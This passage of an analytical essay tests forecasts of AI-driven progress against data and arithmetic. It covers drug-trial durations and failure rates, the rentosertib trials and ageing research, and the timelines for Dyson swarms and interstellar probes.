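Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay, wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, or considerably further. In September 2026 he said that curing most diseases in 5 to 10 years was possible if researchers used AI at every stage of biomedical work, according to Jiemian News' *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026). On 10 November Anthropic began marketing its shares with a video in which he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", as reported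 by Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*

The deadline has hardly moved, since the essay's most aggressive timeline ended in 2036. But the sentence in the video leaves out the condition about powerful AI, and the forecast is now that heart disease will disappear, rather than become easier to treat. Someone selling shares has a reason to sound optimistic, although Amodei was making similar forecasts two years earlier.

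Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, called the timetable impossible. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is closer to Amodei. *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (Ramesh, 2026) reports his suggestion that AI could cut drug development from ten years to months or even weeks. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, replied that his company had tested about 50 AI companies on a database of 10,000 compounds and that none had produced a working drug on its own. His criticism of those companies is fair, but their systems were much weaker than the AI Amodei describes. Most of Anthropic's own drug programmes have not reached human testing.

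### Earlier forecasts of cures

In 1984 Margaret Heckler, the American health secretary, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. According to Yokoo, Japanese experts predicted in 1992 that somebody would develop one by 2003. In 1997 President Clinton set a target of ten years. There is still no vaccine. HIV mutates quickly and inserts itself into its host's DNA. Almost nobody clears the infection naturally, so researchers have no successful immune response to copy. Lenacapavir, which American regulators approved as a preventive drug in 2025, does part of what a vaccine would do. Two injections a year stop nearly all infections.

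The Japanese experts also kept postponing a treatment that stops cancers spreading.

| Survey | Expected year |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 |
| 2010 | 2023 for the technique, 2032 for general use |

The pairs of dates from 1982 to 1992 come from asking the question in two fields, medicine and life science. In 1977 the experts thought practical use was 16 years away, and 33 years later they thought general use was 22 years away. In 2003 the head of the US National Cancer Institute set an even more optimistic goal of ending suffering and death from cancer by 2015.

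Treatment did improve in the meantime. In 1992 about half of Japanese cancer patients survived for five years, and the experts expected that share to pass 70% by 2003. In the United States, five-year survival reached about 70% for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. Progress against hepatitis C was more complete. Researchers identified the virus in 1989, and about 25 years later drug companies were selling pills that cure more than 95% of patients within three months.

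### What made the Covid vaccines fast

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna finalised its vaccine design two days later. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March. The final trial began on 27 July, and American regulators authorised emergency use on 18 December. Design took two days out of about 340, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time.

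The design was quick because earlier researchers had already found out how to stop the immune system from attacking the vaccine's RNA, and had learned from work on a related virus how to hold the key protein in the right shape. Governments then paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped trial phases that they would normally run one after another.

The trial also went faster because Covid was so common. Pfizer's trial enrolled about 44,000 people and recorded 170 cases of Covid, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have needed roughly ten times as long to record as many cases.

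Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the Covid vaccines in about two months. But Moderna's trial gave the two doses 28 days apart and counted infections only from two weeks after the second, so no volunteer's infection could count for the first six weeks. Deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers might have shown sooner that the vaccine worked, though such a trial would have been too small to reveal rare side effects.

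### Where a drug programme spends its years

A drug programme starts with a target, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials mainly check safety, often in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials give the drug to a modest number of patients to see whether it works and at what dose, and Phase 3 trials test it in many more.

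| Stage | Typical time | Share that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | From months to decades | Unknown |
| Finding a molecule | 4.5 years | 49% |
| Animal tests | 1 year | 31% |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 33% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 64% |
| Phase 3 and approval | 4.6 years | 56% |

Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published the figures for molecules and animal tests in 2010. The trial durations are the American biotechnology industry's averages for 2011 to 2020. The trial failure rates are calculated from *Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France*, which uses MIT data to estimate a drug's chance of approval at 10.8% when it enters Phase 1, 16.0% at Phase 2 and 44.1% at Phase 3. Dividing 10.8 by 16.0, for instance, shows that about two thirds of drugs pass Phase 1.

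Trials have not become faster recently. The typical time from first human test to approval was 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). IQVIA (2026), a company that runs and analyses trials, reports that enrolling patients now takes a median of more than 16 months. The IQVIA Institute reports that the gaps between trials also grew by three months.

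So many drugs fail in phase 2 because it is usually the first real test of the target in sick people, and animals are a poor substitute. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviewed 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for sudden injuries and found that 20% led to human trials. Of the 83 drugs whose fate the reviewers could classify, only three were new drugs approved for the injury tested.

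Better tools have not made research cheaper overall. Between 1950 and about 2010, the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell roughly 80-fold, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Computers and gene sequencing improved enormously in those years. Amodei could reply that those tools helped biologists with parts of their work, whereas he expects AI to do nearly all of it.

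Drugs discovered with AI have done well in Phase 1. At small and young companies, 75% of AI-enabled programmes passed it in the latest three-year period, according to IQVIA. If nothing else changed, that pass rate would raise the overall chance of approval only from 10.8% to 12%. In Phase 2, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that four of ten AI-discovered drugs had passed, which is close to the usual rate. With so few drugs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

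### Rentosertib

The AI-discovered drug to follow most closely is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease scars the lungs for unknown reasons and often kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design the molecule. The company went from the target to a molecule ready for final animal tests in about 18 months, about a third of the usual time.

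Rentosertib's first trial in patients enrolled 71 people at 22 sites in China, according to MedPath. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than before, while those on placebo lost 20.3 millilitres, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. The result is promising, but the trial had four groups, so each average came from only about 18 people. The investigators called for longer trials in more varied patients, AJMC reports.

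Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the Phase 3 trial in July, and the first patient took the drug on 9 September. About 320 patients will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well. That fits a timeline of 16 months to enrol the patients, 12 to follow the last one, and perhaps another 12 for analysis and review. Drugs that reach this stage have had about a 44% chance of approval.

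The first volunteer received rentosertib in late 2021, so even if the drug succeeds, human testing will take eight or nine years, only slightly less than the industry's median. The two main trials follow each patient for a total of 64 weeks, about 15% of that time. Most of the rest goes on enrolment, gaps between trials, analysis, fundraising and review. The biology of this disease requires little more than a year of testing, so better organisation could save a lot of time.

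### Faster discovery or fewer failures

Suppose AI cuts the time needed to find a molecule and test it in animals from 5.5 years to one, while trials still take ten years. There are two cases to compare. In the first, drugs fail as often as they do now. In the second, AI also chooses better targets and molecules, so that 75% of drugs pass Phase 1, 60% of those pass Phase 2, and 80% of those that enter Phase 3 win approval. The 60% and 80% figures are guesses.

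| | Today | Faster discovery alone | Faster discovery, fewer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years from target to approval | 15.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials | 11 | 11 | 36 |
| Phase 3 trials needed for 36 approvals | 82 | 82 | 45 |

Faster discovery could still produce more medicines if companies used it to test more molecules. To get 36 approvals at today's failure rates, they would have to start 333 drugs in Phase 1 and find enough patients for all the trials that followed. Enrolment is already slow, and adding many more candidates could make it slower. If a larger share of drugs succeeded, companies would need far fewer patients to get the same number of approvals.

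Even if every drug that entered trials succeeded, approvals would rise only about ninefold. Companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide in 2025, so perfect success would give about 730 a year, and the second case would give about 260. Fitting a century of launches at the 2025 rate into ten years would require 790 a year. Amodei could fairly object that launches are a poor measure, because one general method, such as RNA vaccines, can work against many diseases.

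In both cases, a typical new drug would still take more than ten years to go from target to approval, because trials would take as long as they do now. The second case would be easy to test once about 100 AI-discovered drugs have finished Phase 2. A success rate near 60% would be far outside the range expected by chance if the true rate were still today's 36%.

### How short a trial could be

Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The statistics support him. To compare two equal groups, a trial needs roughly

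*n* = 16/*d*²

patients in each, where *d* is the drug's effect divided by the normal spread between patients. (This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% threshold.) An effect of 0.2 takes 400 patients per group, and an effect of 0.8 takes only 25. Imatinib, a leukaemia drug that worked spectacularly well, went from its first patient in June 1998 to American approval in May 2001.

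At imatinib's pace, with a year for discovery, researchers could fit two complete attempts into a decade. Amodei assumes each attempt would take about a year, which would allow the "few tries" he thinks most cures need. A trial of a more effective drug needs fewer patients and can enrol them sooner, but researchers must still wait five years to see whether a treated cancer returns. Prevention is even harder to test quickly, because the brain changes of Alzheimer's, which Amodei expects doctors to prevent rather than reverse, can begin 15 or 20 years before symptoms.

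Biomarkers, measurements used in place of the outcome patients care about, can sometimes shorten the wait. In the 1990s regulators began to accept the amount of HIV in the blood as evidence that a drug worked, so companies no longer had to wait for deaths. Other markers have misled doctors. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, and a large trial then found that the drugs increased deaths. AI could search old medical records for better markers, but researchers would still have to confirm that changing the marker changes the outcome. A new marker may therefore save little time for the first drug that relies on it, but years for later ones.

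Simulations and small devices containing living human cells would probably help first by screening out bad drugs before trials begin. Even imperfect versions could predict a drug's effects in people better than tests on rodents do. Replacing a Phase 3 trial would be much harder, because such trials also look for unexpected side effects.

Governments could also change the rules, though faster review would save at most about a year. In 2014 Japan went further and let companies sell some cell and gene therapies after small trials, on condition that they collected more evidence. By 2024 two of the early products had left the market after follow-up failed to confirm that they worked. Such a rule gets treatments to patients sooner but doesn't shorten the time it takes to learn which ones are cures.

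Strong new treatments are therefore plausible within a decade for diseases in which patients visibly improve within months, provided that AI finds much better targets. "Relics of the past" is a much stronger claim. For cancer deaths to fall by 95% before late 2036, the cures would have to be in wide use several years earlier. That leaves perhaps five or six years to discover, test and manufacture them for hundreds of kinds of cancer.

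### Slowing ageing

Amodei also thinks AI could double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He calls this "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. As he acknowledges, much of that rise came from preventing deaths in childhood, a gain that can't be repeated. His better evidence is that some turtles live 200 years and that some drugs lengthen the lives of rats.

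Testing takes much longer in animals closer to humans. In the late 1980s two American groups began feeding monkeys less to see whether they would live longer. More than 20 years later, one group reported that its monkeys lived longer and the other that its monkeys did not. Researchers have proposed giving the diabetes drug metformin to 3,000 volunteers aged 65 to 79 for about six years, to see whether it delays several diseases of old age at once. They have struggled to fund the trial, partly because metformin is cheap and no company would profit much from the result.

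A strong drug would show some benefit sooner. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so a drug that halved the risk at every age would add about eight years of life. If 2% of untreated 70-year-olds die each year, then in a five-year trial with 2,500 people in each group, about 250 would die without the drug and 125 with it, a difference too large to be chance. Adding 75 years this way would require halving the risk more than nine times, to about 1/660 of its original level.

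Amodei hopes for biomarkers of ageing that would let researchers quickly test one treatment after another. Scientists can already estimate a person's age from chemical marks on DNA, but a drug might change the marks without slowing ageing. Amodei concedes in a footnote that people might double the human lifespan within his timeframe of 5 to 10 years and not yet know it. Someone who starts treatment at 70 in 2036 would not turn 150 until 2116.

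## A worked test: Dyson swarms and interstellar probes

In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea behind the Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting a star. Serious proposals use separate collectors because no known material could withstand the stresses in the solid shell that films often show. Self-replicating probes, which build copies of themselves from local materials, would take the same kind of industry to other stars. Forecasters can test much of this with arithmetic because sunlight, orbits and the energy of moving objects are well understood.

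A swarm can be almost any size, and a full one would catch nearly all of the sun's light. The rings of satellites in *AI 2027* contain "trillions of tons" of material by 2035, only a few billionths of the mass of Mercury. One trillion tonnes of fairly sturdy mirrors would cover an area about half that of the Earth's surface and could supply nearly 40,000 times as much energy as the world now uses.

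For this test, suppose the AI from the nanotechnology test also has robots that can do any mining or factory job on Earth.

### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) contains the best-known plan for a full swarm. The paper examines whether one civilization could spread to other galaxies, to show that the absence of visible aliens is even more puzzling than it seems.

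Their raw material is Mercury, which is close to the sun and about 70% metal. Robots would mine the planet and throw the material into space with electromagnetic launchers. Other machines would turn it into mirrors, which would send energy back to Mercury to power more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

- The robots start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch becomes usable energy.
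- A tenth of that energy goes into lifting material off the planet, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram.
- Turning the material into collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

On these assumptions, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of it disappears in the last four years.

The five years are a delay, not a doubling time, because the swarm grows several hundredfold in each five-year cycle. One square kilometre of collectors would lift enough material for another in under three days. Growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings, or one every seven months on average. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) gives a similar number, about 50 doublings from a first factory to a Dyson sphere.

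In a simplified version of the Mercury model, changing the delay has a large effect. The job would take about 55 years with a ten-year delay and about nine years with a one-year delay. Cutting the energy to a tenth would lengthen the job only to about 50 years.

The model's main weakness is that it tracks energy but not machinery. None of the five assumptions limits how fast the robots can build more diggers, refineries and launchers. If the number of those machines takes longer than seven months to double, machinery will limit the swarm's growth instead of energy. The table starts from one square kilometre of collectors.

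| Doubling time | One trillion tonnes of collectors (28 doublings) | Full swarm (55 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 7 months, the average in the Mercury plan | 16 years | 31 years |
| 1 year | 28 years | 55 years |
| 2 years | 56 years | 110 years |
| 6 years | 168 years | 330 years |

Most of Binder's estimates of the doubling time for automated industry on Earth are between one and two years. Doubling might take longer on Mercury, which has no air, water or existing factories, although sunlight there is nearly seven times as strong.

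In *AI 2027*, robots spread through the solar system from 2030 and finish the rings by 2035. If they started with one square kilometre of collectors, they would have to double that area about every nine weeks. The scenario's early robot economy doubles in about a year, but the scenario suggests that later machines might double within weeks. If the collector area doubled once a year, the robots would need 8 million square kilometres working in 2030, more than the area of Australia.

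### Overheating and collisions

A full swarm has two problems that the rings in *AI 2027* largely avoid. The first is waste heat. The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, calculates that Mercury would reach about 97,000 kelvin if it had to radiate away the sun's entire output. The equipment would melt roughly two decades into the plan, long before Mercury got that hot. If the surface had to stay below 2,000 kelvin, around the melting point of its rock and iron, taking the planet apart would take about 850 years, even with half of the energy going into lifting material. At 4,000 kelvin, which only the most heat-resistant materials can survive, it would still take about 50 years.

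Thinner mirrors could largely solve this. Half of Mercury's mass is enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, but Armstrong and Sandberg expect the mirrors to be mostly film about 500 times thinner, held up by struts. The film for a full swarm would use about 0.1% of Mercury, and at 2,000 kelvin the robots could lift that much in less than two years. The heat therefore prevents them from taking the whole planet apart in 31 years but still allows a light swarm.

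Collisions are harder to avoid permanently. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki 2025) estimates that a typical collector would hit another after roughly one orbital period divided by the fraction of the sky that the swarm covers. If the orbits in a full swarm became random, the swarm would destroy itself within about a year. Fragments would hit more collectors, and *Dust to Dust* (2026) describes how this would grind everything down. Armstrong and Sandberg think careful coordination can prevent it. They may be right, but the guidance system would have to keep working indefinitely. By Lacki's rule, a typical collector in a trillion-tonne swarm near Mercury's orbit would go tens of millions of years without a collision, because the swarm would cover so little of the sky.

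### Parts that have to come from Earth

The doublings continue only if the machines can make every part they need, or if somebody keeps sending the parts they can't make. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a spacecraft of about 70 kilograms that mines asteroids and prints about 70% of the mass of each copy. It carries chips, solar cells and optical parts from Earth, because the machines that make them are too big and complex for it to copy, and it can't make more copies once those parts run out.

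If a share *s* of the swarm's mass has to come from Earth, the swarm can grow only as fast as rockets deliver that share. Each imported tonne supports only 1/*s* tonnes of swarm, or about 3.3 tonnes if the share is 30%. Even at 1%, a trillion-tonne swarm would need 10 billion tonnes from Earth, or 100 million flights by a rocket that carries 100 tonnes.

Other plans also depend on Earth at first. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes building the collectors on Mars. Human crews would go there to repair robots and do complex tasks. Scarce materials would still arrive with the third round of launches, when the robots begin to make more robots.

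The AI in this test could run a large mining and manufacturing operation without people, which would remove one of the main obstacles here. Borgue and Hein kept their probe small partly because the AI of 2020 could not do that. The AI in this test would still have to develop a chip factory that works on another planet and can build a second chip factory from the local rock. Nobody has built a machine that copies itself completely from raw rock, even on Earth. Existing self-copying robots assemble their copies from ready-made parts.

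### O'Neill's settlements

The closest historical test of such a plan is Gerard O'Neill's proposal for space settlements. In *The Colonization of Space*, O'Neill (1974) proposed a first settlement in 1988 and thought three larger models could follow by 1996, 2002 and 2008. From about 2014, the number of settlements would double every six years. The first would weigh 500,000 tonnes, but 98% of that would come from the Moon. O'Neill estimated that it would cost $30.7 billion in 1972 dollars, slightly less than Apollo.

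He assumed that freight to the building site, a stable point as far from Earth as the Moon, would cost $425 a pound, or about $5,600 a kilogram in 2018 dollars. According to *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, NASA was then planning on $10.5 million for each Space Shuttle flight, in 1971 dollars. The actual cost, adjusted for inflation, was more than 20 times the planned figure. *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018) puts it at $1.5 billion a flight, or $54,500 a kilogram, which covers only the trip to low Earth orbit.

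The Shuttle's low flight rate would have been a problem too. O'Neill's later, more detailed plan called for about 3,000 cargo flights in six years. The Space Review's *Revisiting Island One* calculates that 10 to 20 vehicles could have flown them at the planned rate, but that the plan would have needed 150 to 200 at the Shuttle's actual rate of about three flights per vehicle per year.

Launch prices have since come close to what O'Neill assumed. Jones gives $2,720 a kilogram for SpaceX's Falcon 9. If the rest of the journey multiplies the price by four, as O'Neill thought, freight to his site would cost about $11,000 a kilogram, only twice his figure. Yet nobody is building a settlement. Expensive launches explain why the first one was not ready in 1988, but the bigger obstacles now are that there is no buyer and no mine or factory on the Moon.

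O'Neill's doublings never began because nobody took the first step. The 31 years in the Mercury plan also leave out the first step, because they start with a working robot mine already on Mercury, where no spacecraft has made a soft landing.

### The energy of a fast spacecraft

A spacecraft of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has a kinetic energy of

*E* = (*γ* − 1)*mc*², where *γ* = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

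and *c* is the speed of light. At half the speed of light, *γ* is about 1.155, so each kilogram carries about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules. At 99%, *γ* is about 7.09 and each kilogram carries about 39 times as much. The table compares this with the roughly 6.4 × 10²⁰ joules that the world uses each year. The nearest star is 4.24 light years away.

| | Half of light speed | 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
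| Energy per kilogram | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules |
| Energy of a 1,000-tonne craft | 22 years of world energy use | 850 years of world energy use |
| Journey to the nearest star | 8.5 years | 4.3 years |
| Launch until Earth hears of the arrival | 12.7 years | 8.5 years |

These figures leave out losses and braking. If half of the launcher's energy is lost, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the energy needed doubles.

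A trillion-tonne swarm could supply enough energy in about ten hours to accelerate the 1,000-tonne craft to half the speed of light. A small probe does not need a swarm, since a one-kilogram craft at that speed has as much kinetic energy as a large power station produces in about 160 days.

The launcher is a bigger problem. To reach half the speed of light, a craft accelerating at 1,000 times Earth's gravity would need a track about nine times as long as the distance from the Earth to the sun. At a million times Earth's gravity, the track would still be 1.4 million kilometres long. Lasers or particle beams could push a craft without a track, but Armstrong and Sandberg don't work out a launcher in detail. The fastest spacecraft so far, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, reached about 0.06% of light speed while falling towards the sun.

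### Braking at the target

A probe that cannot slow down will cross another solar system within hours and make no copies of itself. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes brake with rockets, so the launcher must also accelerate the rocket fuel. Their figures can be used to calculate how much of a 1,000-tonne craft would be left after it stopped.

| Braking rocket | From half of light speed | From 99% of light speed |
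|---|---|---|
| Antimatter | 380 tonnes | 9 tonnes |
| Fusion | 1.5 tonnes | 0.02 milligrams |
| Fission | 1 kilogram | Practically nothing |

A fission rocket would have to start out heavier than Jupiter to stop a 30-gram payload from 99% of light speed. None of the three rockets exists. The figures also assume that fission and fusion rockets use nearly all the energy in their fuel. A magnetic sail could save most of the fuel by pushing against the thin gas between the stars to slow the probe, but nobody has tested one on a fast spacecraft.

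The results therefore depend heavily on how small a replicator can be. Armstrong and Sandberg choose 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak. With fusion rockets and a full swarm, they could launch two probes at each of 762 million galaxies using six hours of the sun's output. Their upper limit for the replicator is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design that would take 500 years to copy itself. With that payload, the same launches would take 11,400 years of the sun's output. The acorn is weak support for the 30-gram figure because it grows in soil, with air and water, while a replicator would also have to make rockets.

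The probe would also have to maintain itself for decades. Engineers have kept Voyager 1 working since 1977 by sending it instructions, but a message from a probe at the nearest star and the reply would take eight and a half years in total, so the probe would need a capable AI on board. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) identifies that AI's main task as adapting the probe's design to the materials it finds. Superintelligence could help a great deal with this, but the probe would still need a way to replace worn-out parts.

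### Which dates survive

The estimates below suppose that AI and robots can run industry on Earth by 2030. Apart from the travel times, they are judgements.

| Stage | What it still needs | Dates that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Tests of the mining and copying machines | "A year or two" is plausible for a detailed design |
| First collector made from material in space | A working mine and factory off Earth | The mid-2030s, if the machines work at the first or second attempt |
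| A trillion tonnes of collectors | Doubling every few weeks, or a huge first shipment | 2035 is very unlikely; about 2060 with yearly doubling |
| Full swarm | Complete copying and permanent guidance | The 2060s at the earliest, unless doubling takes much less than seven months |
| Launch of a one-kilogram probe | A launcher | The 2030s are possible |
| Arrival at the nearest star | Time | At least 4.3 years after launch, even at 99% of light speed |

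Progress towards the first collector is less advanced than current satellite plans might suggest. SpaceX has applied to launch up to a million orbiting data centres and plans to launch the first in 2027, with solar panels 70 metres across, according to Satellite Today's *September 2026 Issue* (2026). A million of them could easily have more panel area than the Mercury plan starts with. But factories on Earth would make every satellite, so the fleet would not grow by itself.

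Cotra's "year or two" for near-light-speed spacecraft could therefore still be right if "develop" means producing a design. Launching one that soon would also require building the launcher in the same period, which is hard to believe for anything much heavier than a few grams. No amount of intelligence could get a probe to another star in that time. A probe that left on 1 January 2030 at 99% of light speed would reach the nearest star in April 2034, and its signal would reach Earth in mid-2038.

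Engineers could test self-replication sooner by sending a machine to a nearby asteroid and seeing whether it builds a complete copy of itself, including the chips, and whether that copy builds another. Success would make the short doubling times much more believable, but braking from high speed would still need a separate test.
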